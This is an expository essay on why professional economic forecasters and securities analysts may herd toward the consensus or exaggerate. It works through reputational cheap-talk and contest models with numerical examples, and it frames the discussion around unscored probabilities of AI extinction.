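# Herding and contrarianism among professional forecasters, and what they imply for unscored probabilities of AI extinction

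## What is a forecaster paid for, and what would an honest forecast look like?

Professional forecasters are paid to predict figures such as next year's economic growth, next quarter's inflation or a company's profit. Economists who study them ask whether the published numbers match what the forecasters believe. A forecaster herds when she reports a number closer to the common expectation, or to the average of her colleagues' forecasts (the consensus forecast), than her own best estimate is. She exaggerates when she reports one further away. Either can raise her income, which depends on what clients, employers and newspapers think of her, and only partly on her accuracy. Most of the evidence concerns economists and securities analysts. The same question arises for people who state a probability that AI will cause human extinction, though their forecasts, unlike an economist's, are not scored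 against outcomes.

### Who forecasts, and for what reward

Macroeconomic forecasters work for banks, securities firms, industrial corporations and consultancies. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, describes two parts of their job. They advise their firm's managers, and a bad forecast costs the firm money by leading to bad plans. They also advertise the firm, through talks and television appearances, to clients who want to be entertained as well as informed. Independent consultants use this publicity to sell their own services.

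Forecasters can advertise their firms through surveys that publish their names. *Business Week* printed economists' forecasts in its year-end issue, with a profile of whoever had come closest the year before, including a photograph and the name of the firm. The *Wall Street Journal* gave its winner a separate article. *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a monthly newsletter that compiles dozens of forecasts, held an annual dinner in the winner's honour. The losers got little bad publicity, since firms submit their forecasts for free and the press has good reason not to embarrass them. Winning can also help a forecaster's career. When Laurence Meyer was nominated to the board of the US Federal Reserve in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice produced *Blue Chip*'s top forecast in recent years. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) adds that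 Alan Greenspan also spent most of his career before the Fed running a firm that sold forecasts and research.

Other surveys withhold forecasters' names. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia releases individual answers to its Livingston Survey under identification numbers only. It also runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, also anonymous, which about 40 forecasters answer each quarter. Anonymity should remove the motive for posing, but *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) gives evidence that respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, for convenience, submit the same numbers they publish elsewhere under their own names.

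There is direct evidence on the pay of securities analysts, who forecast company profits and recommend whether to buy shares. *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) uses the compensation files of a leading Wall Street bank from 1988 to 2005. Median pay, in 2005 dollars, rose from $397,675 in 1994 to $1,148,435 in 2001, almost entirely through bonuses. Forecast accuracy had no detectable effect on pay. But analysts rated "All-Stars" by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, based on votes by professional investors, earned 61% more than unrated colleagues, with other factors held constant. When the same analyst gained or lost the rating, pay changed by only 16%, so much of the 61% probably reflects differences between the analysts rather than the rating itself.

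Accuracy did affect who kept the job. Analysts who left for lower-status banks, or disappeared from the main database of forecasts, had made larger errors than others covering the same stocks. Groysberg and colleagues liken the arrangement to a contract with penalties for disastrous performance but no incentives across the normal range. They doubt that their results apply to smaller brokerages.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, had no data on pay, but they tracked roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000 and recorded moves to more or less prestigious houses. Extremely inaccurate analysts were about 62% more likely than others to move down, and extremely accurate ones were about 52% more likely to move up. Optimism about the stocks they covered also helped analysts' careers, presumably because it brought business to their brokerage houses.

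### The presumption of honesty, and the doubt

Researchers who use these surveys to measure expectations have to assume that forecasters mean what they report. Keane and Runkle gave the standard defence of this assumption in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts* (1990). They argued that professionals have an economic reason to be accurate because they sell their forecasts, and that they give the survey the same numbers they sell. In *Are Financial Analysts' Forecasts of Corporate Profits Rational?* (1998), they put it more bluntly, writing that analysts' "livelihoods depend on the accuracy of their forecasts".

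Keane and Runkle tested individual forecasts, where earlier studies had mostly used averages, and compared them with the price data as first published. They could not reject the hypothesis that forecasters were rational, which most previous studies had rejected. According to Laster and colleagues, Bonham and Cohen later objected that the tests left out important economic data that forecasters could have looked up at the time.

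Some conclusions that seem unrelated to honesty also depend on this presumption. Keane and Runkle found that public information could not explain why forecasters disagreed, and inferred that each must know something the others did not. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, pointed out that this follows only if everyone reports honestly, since forecasters who deliberately made their forecasts differ would disagree as well.

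Pay records suggest that the premise that forecasters are paid for accuracy is about half right for analysts, whose livelihoods depend on not being terrible at forecasting. The premise is harder to defend for economists. Laster and colleagues cite earlier work by Zarnowitz and Braun, which found that the consensus forecast is more accurate than virtually every individual forecaster. The consensus is public, so an employer who wanted only an accurate growth number could subscribe to the newsletter and copy the average. Firms that keep their own forecasters must therefore be buying something else too.

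The most quoted expression of doubt comes from Croushore's *The Livingston Survey* (1997), in a passage explaining why the survey keeps individual forecasts anonymous. Participants are unpaid. If their names appeared beside their forecasts, he wrote, some "might shade their forecasts more toward the consensus" to avoid bad publicity when wrong, and others "might make unusually bold forecasts, hoping to stand out from the crowd". Ottaviani and Sørensen quote the remark without its "if", which makes it sound like an observation about survey participants. Croushore was guessing what would happen if the survey named them, and he offered no data. By his account, James Pesando had raised the same suspicion in 1975, when the Livingston inflation forecasts failed his tests of rationality. Either Wall Street's economists were irrational, which was hard to believe of people who would lose money by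 it, or the survey had not captured their true forecasts.

Croushore's two temptations push forecasts in opposite directions. To find out which is stronger, a researcher needs a definition of an honest forecast to measure both against.

### The honest forecast

The model that most of this literature now uses comes from Ottaviani and Sørensen. There is some quantity *x* that nobody knows yet, say next year's growth in per cent. Everyone shares a prior, meaning what they all expect of *x* before any forecaster adds private information. The prior is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean *m* and precision *v*, where precision is one divided by the variance, so that a high precision means a narrow bell. Each forecaster then receives a private signal *s*, which equals the true *x* plus some noise of her own, and the signal has precision *t*. The honest forecast *h* is what she expects of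 *x* once she has combined the two:

h = (t·s + v·m) / (t + v)

This is a weighted average that gives more weight to the more precise source. In the normal model it minimises the expected squared error, and any other expected penalty that is the same for overshooting and undershooting by equal amounts.

Suppose the common view gives a forecaster a prior mean of 2% for growth, and her own work points to 4%. Both have a precision of 1, so she gives them equal weight, and her honest forecast is (1·4 + 1·2)/2 = 3%. The precisions add up to 2, so the standard deviation falls from 1 percentage point with either source alone to about 0.7 with both.

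Reporting 4 would be a worse forecast, even though it may look more candid because 4 is what she found. She knows that her signal is noisy, and she would be ignoring real information in the prior.

An outsider also cannot tell from a single number whether a forecast is honest. If the prior were three times as precise as the forecaster's signal, the honest forecast would be 2.5. A published 2.5 could therefore come from an honest forecaster with weak information or from a herding forecaster with better information.

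These economists can have private signals even though they all read the same official statistics. Ottaviani and Sørensen report the industry view that forecasters share the data but interpret them with different models. On their reading, knowledge of one's own model can count as private information. Some such private information has to exist, because honest forecasters with the same prior and the same evidence would all publish the same figure, and published forecasts differ.

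The model's forecasters do not care what anyone does with the forecast, unlike an analyst whose bank wants to sell the shares. The model also assumes that the forecast does not influence *x* and that everyone eventually sees *x*.

### The orthogonality test

A researcher never sees *s*, so she cannot work out the honest forecast and compare it with the published one. The orthogonality test uses only forecasts and outcomes, which she does have, to check whether forecasts are uncorrelated with their errors.

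The reasoning goes like this. When an honest forecaster publishes, she expects her error to be zero on average, whatever number she has arrived at. If her high forecasts regularly turned out too high, she could have improved them by lowering them, and so they were not her best estimates. With the error defined as forecast minus outcome, the algebra takes one line:

E[h·(h − x)] = E[h·E(h − x | s)] = E[h·0] = 0

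E stands for the average, and the bar means "given". Once the signal is given, *h* is a fixed number, and the average of *x* is *h* by definition.

In the example, growth averages 3 when the signal is 4 and 1 when the signal is 0. Different reporting habits then produce different patterns in the data.

| Habit | Forecast after signal 4 (growth averages 3) | Forecast after signal 0 (growth averages 1) | Correlation of forecast with error |
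|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 1 | zero |
| Herding halfway to the prior | 2.5 | 1.5 | negative |
| Exaggerating by half a point | 3.5 | 0.5 | positive |
| Reporting the raw signal | 4 | 0 | positive |
| Repeating the prior | 2 | 2 | zero |

The herding forecaster's high forecasts are too low and her low forecasts are too high. These errors cancel, so the simplest check, whether a forecaster's errors average zero, would miss her. Croushore describes a better check, plotting outcomes against forecasts to see whether the points lie around the 45-degree line, as they do for honest forecasts. In the example, the herding forecaster's points follow a line twice as steep, and the exaggerating forecaster's points follow a line flatter than 45 degrees.

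The bottom row of the table shows that a forecaster can herd completely and still pass, by ignoring her signal and forecasting the prior, 2, every year. Runkle and Keane's *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?* sets a stricter standard, that a rational forecaster's errors should be unpredictable from any relevant information she had. The forecaster who repeats the prior fails this standard because her signal predicts her errors, but researchers can't see her signal. They can check her errors against public data instead, which helps less here.

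Failing the test does not prove that a forecaster is acting strategically either. A forecaster who loses more from overshooting than from undershooting will generally fail it, as Granger and Zellner each showed, and so will one who sincerely overestimates the quality of her signal.

Scoring forecasts also requires accurate records of both the forecasts and the outcomes. Statistical offices revise growth figures long after the event, and a forecast that looks wrong against the first release may look fine against the latest. The columnist Joseph Livingston used to adjust his respondents' forecasts before printing them if new data had come in meanwhile. That was sensible journalism, but it made the early academic tests unreliable until John Carlson obtained the original answers for a 1977 study.

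### Why smooth forecasts do not show herding

Ottaviani and Sørensen plot the *Business Week* forecasts of US growth for 1972 to 2004 against actual growth. The forecasts varied less than growth did, and tended to be too low in strong years and too high in weak ones. The popular press often takes this for herd behaviour.

Honest forecasts would look the same. Any outcome equals the forecast plus whatever the forecast missed. By orthogonality those two parts are uncorrelated when the forecast is honest, so their variances (written V) simply add:

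V(x) = V(h) + V(x − h)

Unless forecasters can predict outcomes perfectly, the last term is positive, so honest forecasts must vary less than outcomes. In the running example, growth has a variance of 1 and the honest forecast has a variance of one half. Suppose growth comes in at 4. The forecasters' private signals scatter around 4 but their honest forecasts scatter around 3, so the average forecast is a full point too low even though nobody has shaded theirs. The consensus of a large group has a variance of only one quarter.

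The mistake is sorting the years by outcome. Picking out the boom years and finding that forecasts were too low in them uses knowledge that no forecaster had. The orthogonality test sorts the years by forecast instead, which is fair because the forecaster knew her own forecast.

Tight clustering misleads in much the same way. In the example, honest forecasts for a given year have a standard deviation of 0.5 around their average. If public information were poorer, with a prior precision of a quarter, honest forecasters would give their own signals more weight and the spread would widen to 0.8. A tight cluster may therefore mean only that the year looked easy to forecast. The *Business Week* data loosely fit this pattern. Ottaviani and Sørensen found more disagreement in years when the consensus missed by more, but the coefficient of 0.105, with a standard error of 0.058, falls just short of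 conventional statistical significance.

### A forecast without an outcome

All of this depends on observing *x*. Researchers need it to test forecasts, and clients need it to learn whom to trust. A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe (the exact definition varies by speaker). That person may well have private information, and usually has a reputation to protect. But no one will ever reward or penalise them for the number based on the outcome, so it is an unscored probability.

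## Why would a wish to look accurate pull a forecast toward the consensus?

Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that, under quite ordinary conditions, a forecaster who wants people to think her accurate can have reason to publish something other than her best estimate. They call their model reputational cheap talk because making a forecast is free, and the forecaster gains from it only through what it leads others to think of her ability.

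### Clients rate the signal

In the model, neither a forecaster nor her clients know how talented she is. More talented forecasters receive private signals that tend to be closer to the truth. The forecaster sees her signal and publishes a forecast. After everyone learns the outcome, clients use it and her forecast to revise their opinion of her talent.

Clients' judgment of a forecaster depends on whether they compare the outcome with the forecast or with the private signal behind it. In the example, the prior mean for growth is 2% and the prior and the signal each have a precision of 1, so an honest forecast lies halfway between 2% and the signal. Suppose Ann forecasts 3%, Ben forecasts 4%, clients believe both are honest, and growth comes in at 4%. Ben looks better if clients compare only the forecasts, but they can work out that Ann's signal was 4% and Ben's was 6%. Ann's signal was exactly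 right, and she missed by a point only because she gave the prior its proper weight. Ben's signal was two points too high, and the prior happened to pull his forecast back to the right answer. Clients can get the prior for free and are paying for private information, so they should think better of Ann.

Before anyone knows the outcome, a forecaster whose signal is 4 has an honest forecast of 3. If she publishes 3, clients will infer a signal of 4, which is a point above the growth she expects. She would do better if they inferred a signal of 3, her best estimate of growth. She therefore publishes 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3, because that forecast leads them to infer 3.

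| Published forecast | Signal that trusting clients infer | Expected squared gap between that signal and growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (her raw signal) | 6 | 9.5 |
| 3 (honest) | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 (the prior) | 2 | 1.5 |

The remaining 0.5 is the variance of growth given her signal, which she can't reduce by changing her forecast. When the precisions are equal, an honest forecast helps her reputation no more than repeating what everyone already thought. Marinovic and colleagues use the squared gap as their measure. Ottaviani and Sørensen get the same 2.5 under more general assumptions, as long as a signal closer to the outcome is stronger evidence of talent.

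In general, the shaded forecast *d* is

d = m + (t / (t + v))² · (s − m)

The honest forecast moves from the prior mean toward the signal by a fraction t/(t + v) of the distance between them, and the shaded forecast moves by the square of that fraction. Shading therefore removes a larger share of the honest forecast's movement when the prior is stronger. If the prior were three times as precise as the signal, the honest forecast would be 2.5 and the shaded one 2.125, so shading would remove three quarters of the distance between her honest forecast and the prior mean. With no prior information or a perfect signal, the fraction is 1 and she has no reason to shade.

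The forecaster in this model is dishonest even though nobody is trying to sell anything. In Crawford and Sobel's original cheap-talk model (1982), summarised in *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi 2018), the expert and the listener want different decisions, as a broker and an investor might. Here the conflict is statistical, and Marinovic and colleagues trace it to the weight a forecast gives to public information. Clients want to remove the prior from the forecast to see what the forecaster knew, while she wants to use the prior to predict growth.

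Ottaviani and Sørensen note that clients could get honest forecasts by promising to judge a forecaster only on the gap between her published number and the outcome, or by naively mistaking her forecast for her signal. But clients have a reason to break the promise once the outcome is known, because keeping it would oblige them to rank Ben above Ann.

### What happens when clients expect the shading

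Publishing 2.5 helps the forecaster only if clients believe it is her honest forecast. Clients who know about the shading will read 2.5 as a signal of 4, so the shading gains her nothing. She would then rather publish 2.25, which they would read as a signal of 3. If they work that out too, she moves to 2.125, and so on toward 2.

If clients can work back from each forecast to a single signal, no fixed rule for turning signals into forecasts can stop this slide, because a forecaster with a signal of 4 would rather publish the number that stands for a signal of 3. In an equilibrium, everyone's expectations about everyone else are correct and nobody gains by changing course. Ottaviani and Sørensen's central result is that no equilibrium of this game lets clients recover the forecaster's signal.

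The forecaster can still credibly convey whether her signal was above or below 2. If it was 4, she expects high growth, and if growth does turn out high, clients will think better of her for having said "above". If it was exactly 2, she is indifferent between the two messages, which is why 2 works as the dividing line. Clients who hear "above" should expect growth of 2.56 on average, and clients who hear "below" should expect 1.44. If she states her message as a number, she publishes 2.56 whether her signal was 4 or 2.1.

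She understates when her signal is 4, since her honest forecast is 3, and overstates when her signal is 2.1, since her honest forecast is 2.05. These misstatements cancel, so her forecasts are coarse but not biased on average. Marinovic and colleagues describe her as able to communicate the direction of her signal but not its intensity.

In the example, the expected squared error is 1 for a forecaster who repeats the prior, 0.5 for an honest one and about 0.68 for one who can only say "above" or "below". Her wish to look good therefore loses a bit more than a third of the improvement an honest forecast would make over the prior. There is also a worse equilibrium, in which she publishes the same forecast every year and clients reasonably ignore her.

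When clients trust a forecaster, concern for her reputation gives her an incentive to move toward the prior. In equilibrium, clients no longer trust her, and her forecast carries less information without leaning either way. People often summarise the theory as "reputation makes forecasters herd", which confuses the incentive with the equilibrium. The two would also look different in data. The forecaster who publishes 2.5 fails the orthogonality test, but the one who publishes 2.56 passes, because growth averages exactly 2.56 when she publishes that number. To detect the lost information, a researcher would have to show that her private signal still predicts growth after accounting for her forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) set out that test in *Reputational cheap talk* and concede that researchers can rarely run it, since they don't have the signal.

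Taken literally, the equilibrium is hard to reconcile with actual surveys, in which economists publish many different numbers. This doesn't refute the theory, because the incentive to shade a forecast toward the consensus can still affect published forecasts if clients are not fully rational or if the forecaster has some other stake in the number.

For instance, suppose an employer also penalises her directly for errors in the published forecast. This penalty is 1 unit per squared point of error, and her reputational penalty is 0.12 units per squared point between the signal clients infer and actual growth. In one equilibrium, she moves 30% of the way from the prior to her signal, while an honest forecaster would move 50%. With a signal of 4, she publishes 2.6 instead of an honest 3. Clients know that she shades her forecast and can work out her signal, but she still can't gain by stopping,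 because they would read a 3 as a signal of more than 5. If the reputational penalty rises above 0.125 units, this kind of equilibrium disappears and her forecasts become vague again. Marinovic and colleagues find the same pattern when forecasters compete for a prize for beating rivals instead of facing a direct penalty for errors. Shading persists if reputation matters more than some threshold, but precise communication collapses if it matters too much.

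### How general is the result?

*Reputational cheap talk* drops the assumption of bell curves and finds that an expert with a continuous range of possible signals can almost never report honestly. The exceptions are special cases, such as when there is no prior information, or when a signal is either exactly right or pure noise. In the second case, only the number she received has any chance of being exactly right, so she may as well report it.

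A more useful exception arises when there are only two possible signals, say "boom" and "slump". An expert whose signal is right three times in four can report it honestly as long as the prior probability of a boom is between 25% and 75%. Within that range, the outcome her signal points to becomes the more likely one, so reporting it also gives her the best chance of being right. Outside that range, an expert who receives the unexpected signal still thinks the expected outcome is more likely, so she reports that outcome instead of her signal.

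The direction of the pull also depends on the assumption that the forecaster knows no more about her own talent than her clients do, which Ottaviani and Sørensen admit is questionable for anyone who has been in the job for a while. A talented forecaster has good signals and rightly gives them more weight, so her honest forecasts tend to be further from the prior. If she knows she is talented, or wants clients to think so, she can signal it by forecasting far from the prior. They conclude that concern for reputation gives forecasters a reason to be conservative if they don't know their ability and to exaggerate if they know it well enough, so a novice and a veteran could shade their forecasts in opposite directions.

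When experts' errors are independent and each cares about her reputation in the ordinary way, each leans toward the prior just as she would if she were the only forecaster. A model needs other assumptions to produce forecasters who copy each other.

### Copying the person who spoke first

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that when managers invest one after another, a manager worried about his reputation may imitate the previous one and ignore what he knows himself. This can be rational for him even though it is wasteful for everyone else. Their key assumption is that able managers tend to receive similar signals because they are observing the same reality, while the signals of less able managers are independent noise.

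A small made-up case shows why that matters. A boom and a slump are equally likely. Half of all forecasters are able, and the able ones all receive the same signal, which is right three times in four. The rest may as well toss a coin. Ann forecasts a boom. Ben heard her, and it is his turn. If clients take both forecasts at face value, this is the probability they will put on Ben being able once the outcome is known:

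| Ben's forecast | A boom follows | A slump follows |
|---|---|---|
| Boom, like Ann | 64% | 50% |
| Slump | 17% | 50% |

If Ann forecasts a boom and Ben forecasts a slump, they can't both be able. If a boom follows, clients conclude that Ben was probably the one guessing. If a slump follows, he gets credit for being right, but his disagreement with Ann offsets it, so his reputation doesn't change. If he agrees with Ann and both are wrong, his reputation doesn't change either, because clients reason that the able forecasters may all have been misled together.

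So Ben should say "boom" whatever his signal was. Even if he were certain of a slump, he would gain nothing by announcing it. Once clients realise this, they learn nothing from his forecast, either about the economy or about him.

This model of herding fits securities analysts, who publish on different days and can read each other's work, better than it fits economists who answer a survey at the same time.

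Scharfstein and Stein's assumption about similar signals has turned out to matter less than they thought. Marinovic and colleagues report Ottaviani and Sørensen's later result that the second forecaster can end up copying the first even when able forecasters' errors are independent. Ben's reputation then depends only on whether he is right, and Ann's forecast is evidence about what will happen. If the prior leans even slightly toward a boom, her "boom" signal cancels his "slump" signal and a boom remains slightly more likely, so saying "boom" gives him the best chance of being right.

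### Copying as sincere learning

That last version of Ben sincerely thinks a boom is more likely. Economists call this an information cascade, or statistical herding, and it doesn't require any concern for reputation. The idea comes from papers that Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published in 1992.

Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and each forecaster has a private signal that is right two times in three. Forecasters take turns announcing the outcome they think likelier, and follow their own signal if the evidence is balanced. The first two say "boom". The third has a slump signal, but she can infer that the first two had boom signals, so she says "boom" too. The fourth knows that the third would have said "boom" whatever her signal, so he learns nothing from her and also says "boom", as does everyone after him. If a slump is actually coming, there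 is a one in nine chance that the first two forecasters both say "boom" and everyone else follows them.

A cascade and a reputational herd look alike from outside because in both, a string of people make the same forecast and their private information goes unused. But in a cascade, each forecaster honestly reports what they believe after hearing the earlier forecasts. A private bet would show the difference. The third forecaster in the cascade would bet on a boom, in line with their public forecast. Scharfstein and Stein's Ben, if he was sure of a slump, would forecast a boom in public but bet on a slump.

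A cascade also depends on forecasters having only crude options to choose from. Suppose the third forecaster sees a bust signal after two boom signals and can announce a 67% chance of a boom, when a third boom signal would have led her to announce 89%. Everyone after her could then work out what she saw. Numerical forecasts should therefore be less prone to cascades than buy-or-sell recommendations. But they don't protect against reputational herding, because a forecaster can choose the number that hides her signal.

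### Testing the theory with coloured balls

Outside a laboratory, researchers can't see what signal a forecaster received. For *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) therefore supplied the signals in an experiment with 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan.

Each participant was either a reporter or an evaluator throughout. A computer drew a ball with an outer shell and a hidden core, each of them blue or orange. The ball came from one of two equally likely urns, and neither player knew which. Shell and core always matched in the informative urn but were unrelated in the uninformative one. The reporter saw the shell and had to report its colour. The evaluator saw the report, then the core, and stated the probability that the urn was informative. The evaluator earned more for judging this probability well, and the reporter earned more the higher it was.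 In forecasting terms, the core is the outcome, the shell is the private signal, and the type of urn is the forecaster's talent.

The experimenters varied the prior by giving six of every ten balls a blue core in some blocks of the experiment and eight of every ten in others. Reporters who saw a blue shell had to report blue, but those who saw an orange shell could tell the truth or claim it was blue.

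In theory, when six cores in ten are blue, a reporter who sees an orange shell should believe that the core is orange with probability two thirds. Reporting orange then gives her the best chance of a match, and honesty can be an equilibrium, although lying can be one too. When eight in ten are blue, the probability of an orange core is only 43% even after she sees an orange shell. She should then always claim blue, and reporters lie in the only equilibrium. The switch comes at a prior of 75%, as in the two-signal case above.

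Reporters chose in advance what they would do if the shell was orange. After practice, they chose to tell the truth 49% of the time with the weaker prior and 37% of the time with the stronger one. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts, but much smaller than a switch from honesty to lying. About 41% of reporters mostly lied under both priors, and 30% mostly told the truth under both, perhaps because they dislike lying. Only 15% changed their behaviour with the prior as the theory predicts.

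More surprisingly, evaluators punished errors hardest in the treatment where an error revealed least about talent. A reporter who wrongly says "blue" may have seen a blue shell that didn't match the core, which proves the urn uninformative, or she may have seen an orange shell and lied, in which case her signal was right. The more reporters lie, the more forgiving an evaluator should be of a wrong "blue". With the stronger prior, an evaluator who knew how often reporters lied would still have given the urn a 44% chance of being informative after such an error, but the actual evaluators gave it 30% on average. With the weaker prior, where reporters lied less, those figures were 40% and 35%. Meloso and colleagues can reproduce this pattern with a model in which evaluators take an accurate report for an honest one and an inaccurate report for a lie.

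An earlier working-paper version of *Looking into Crystal Balls* emphasized two findings that standard theory did not predict. One was the large share of truthful reports even where lying paid better. The other was this overreaction to accuracy, together with the evaluators' trouble in learning what reporters were doing. The final version puts more stress on how common lying was, even where honesty could have been an equilibrium. Both descriptions fit the data. Under the strong prior, 37% told the truth when theory predicts that nobody would, and under the weak prior, about half lied when honesty would have paid very slightly better.

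The overreaction made lying less attractive than it would have been with well-calibrated evaluators, because a wrong "blue" lowered a reporter's rating more. But under the strong prior, lying still raised a reporter's expected rating by about 10 points out of 100.

The experimenters replaced the evaluators with computers to test whether reporters were lying because they distrusted the evaluators. With a program that always treated the report as truthful, truth-telling rose by 17 percentage points, to about two thirds, under the weak prior but hardly changed under the strong one. With a program that started with no assumption about whether reports were truthful and adjusted with experience, people behaved just as they did with human evaluators. Trust therefore seems to increase truth-telling only when the prior is weak.

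I would count this as good evidence for the basic mechanism, that people suppress signals which contradict a strong common expectation.

However, the design could not have revealed exaggeration, because reporters could lie only toward the expected colour. With only two colours to choose from, they also could not adjust their reports by small amounts.

In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Ottaviani advised firms to trust experts more when the outcome being forecast is more uncertain. "Uncertain" here means that the shared prior is close to even. The advice also assumes that the outcome will eventually be known and show whether the expert was right.

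### When the expert already has a name to lose

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) study whether a famous expert behaves differently from an unknown one, which none of these models covers. Their paper, *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, is purely theoretical. In their model, an expert advises an organisation to take either a safe option or a risky one. If the organisation tries the risky option, everyone sees whether it worked and revises the expert's reputation. If it takes the safe option, nobody learns anything and her reputation doesn't change.

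She recommends the risky option only if she thinks its chance of success is at least

p* = L / (G + b + L)

where *L* is what a visible failure would cost her in reputation, *G* is what a visible success would gain her, and *b* is any bonus for success. Suppose an unknown consultant would gain 10 from a success and lose 10 from a failure. With no bonus, she recommends the risky option whenever its chance of success is above 50%. A star who would gain only 5 and lose 20 holds out for 80%. A success bonus of 10 would bring the star's threshold down to 57%.

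If there is no bonus, doubling how much the star cares about her reputation doesn't change her choice, because *L* and *G* both double. She is cautious because she has more reputation to lose than to gain. If this account is right, senior experts will recommend risky options less often than juniors, and succeed more often when they do.

The result depends on a condition that the paper calls relative diagnosticity. Roughly, as reputation rises, the damage from a failure has to grow relative to the benefit of a success. Lukyanov and Vlasova give an example with bell-shaped signals in which they say the condition holds, and they acknowledge that if it doesn't hold, the most respected experts may take the most risk. Their algebra doesn't support their further suggestion that star experts are cautious because organisations act on their advice more often, which makes their failures more visible.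 The probability that the organisation follows the advice multiplies gains and losses alike and cancels out of the threshold, so the caution has to come entirely from the imbalance between the damage from failure and the benefit of success.

In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, unlike the earlier ones, an expert can avoid being tested by picking the recommendation that leaves nothing to judge. Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecaster will be judged against the outcome whatever she publishes, and can only choose which signal to be judged on. Lukyanov and Vlasova's prediction about seniority also contradicts the earlier argument that veterans should be the ones to exaggerate because they know how good they are. They offer no data to settle the disagreement, and they suggest that the pattern may not run in one direction over a whole career, since newcomers may take risks to build a record and then grow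 careful once they have one.

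## When does it pay to stand out?

Any number of forecasters can have a good reputation at once, but a survey usually has only one winner. *Business Week* profiled the economist who had come closest, and an economist whose error was a tenth of a point larger got nothing. Student meteorologists compete on similar terms in the National Collegiate Weather Forecasting Contest. According to Marinovic and colleagues, companies such as Corning also use contests to collect information from experts inside and outside the firm.

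A patient client would ignore the ranking and look at the size of each forecaster's errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that rankings matter anyway because people have limited attention and remember who came first more easily than how accurate everyone was. A single large prize is also simple to pay and attracts publicity, as Netflix's $1 million contest for predicting film ratings did.

### Sharing the prize with fewer rivals

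In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, a very large number of forecasters with equally precise signals publish at the same time. Whoever comes closest to the outcome wins a prize, which grows with the number of entrants, and those who tie share it. With so many entrants, someone lands on every possible figure. A forecaster therefore wins only if hers is exactly right, and she then shares the prize with everyone else who chose the same figure. Her expected winnings are proportional to

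(chance that her figure is right) / (number of forecasters who choose that figure when it is right)

In the running example, the forecaster has a prior mean of 2% and a signal of 4%, and her honest forecast is 3%. The table shows what happens if she moves away from 3% while all her rivals forecast honestly. Each quantity is set to 100 at the honest forecast.

| Her forecast | Chance of being right | Rivals sharing the prize if she is | Expected winnings |
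|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3.1 | 99 | 90 | 110 |
| 3.5 | 78 | 54 | 145 |
| 4 (her raw signal) | 37 | 22 | 165 |
| 4.5 | 11 | 7 | 145 |

Moving her forecast from 3% to 3.1% barely lowers her chance of being right, because 3% is the peak of a bell curve, where the curve is nearly flat. But her rivals all give half their weight to the prior, so few of them forecast correctly when growth is far from 2%. The move therefore cuts the number who would share the prize with her by a tenth. Against honest rivals, she does best by publishing her raw signal of 4%, although she thinks 3% more likely.

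Her rivals can do the same sums. Once they exaggerate too, the crowd around 2% thins out and she has less reason to avoid it. In equilibrium, every forecaster moves from the prior mean toward her signal by the fraction

C = (√(t² + 4tv) − t) / (2v)

where *t* is the precision of the signal and *v* that of the prior. With both at 1, the fraction is 0.618, compared with 0.5 for an honest forecaster, so she publishes 3.24. If the prior were three times as precise as the signal, the fraction would be 0.43 instead of an honest 0.25. A strong prior packs her rivals together and gives her more reason to get away from them. With no prior information, there would be no crowd to avoid, and she would be honest. The same was true of a forecaster shading for her reputation.

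Contest forecasts fail the orthogonality test in the opposite direction from shaded ones, but they lose little accuracy. The forecaster's expected squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.53, compared with 0.68 for a forecaster who cares only about her reputation and can credibly say only "above" or "below". Clients who understand the contest can also infer her signal of 4 from her forecast of 3.24, so they lose none of her information. Marinovic and colleagues therefore suggest that committing to judge forecasters only against each other might produce more informative forecasts.

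Exaggeration even improves the consensus. If growth comes in at 4, a large group of honest forecasters averages 3, while a group of contestants averages 3.24. The contest reduces the expected squared error of the consensus from 0.25 to about 0.15. It makes individual forecasts slightly less accurate but their average considerably more accurate. This calculation assumes many forecasters with independent errors, and economists' errors are less independent than that.

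### Spreading out without disagreeing

Laster and colleagues go further and assume that forecasters have no private information. In their model, forecasters publish different numbers even though they all agree on the probability of each possible outcome. They also know what the others are forecasting, since economists talk to each other constantly and *Blue Chip* prints their numbers every month.

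The forecasters lose money in proportion to the squared error of their forecast. If they are exactly right, they gain a publicity bonus, which they share with anyone else who was. In Laster and colleagues' published version, the penalty corresponds to intensive users of forecasts, who monitor performance closely, and the bonus to occasional users, who go to whoever did best last time.

Suppose 100 forecasters agree on the probabilities in the second column below. If only accuracy counted, they would all forecast 2%. The third column shows their forecasts if only publicity counts. In the last column, each forecaster also loses a quarter of the average forecaster's winnings for every squared percentage point of error.

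| Growth | Agreed probability | Forecasters choosing it, publicity only | Forecasters choosing it, publicity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 1% | 20% | 20 | 19 |
| 2% | 40% | 40 | 52 |
| 3% | 20% | 20 | 19 |
| 4% | 10% | 10 | 5 |

When forecasters care only about publicity, the share of them making each forecast equals the probability that it is right. Of 100 forecasters, 40 share a 40% chance of the prize and ten share a 10% chance, so everyone has the same expected winnings and nobody can gain by moving. If the forecasters were bunched more tightly around a forecast of 2%, one of them could gain by switching to 4%, where fewer people would share the prize.

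These economists agree about everything, so those who forecast 4% don't think 4% growth is any more likely than their colleagues do. But a newspaper reader who saw the forecasts would conclude that they disagreed about whether growth would be zero or 4%.

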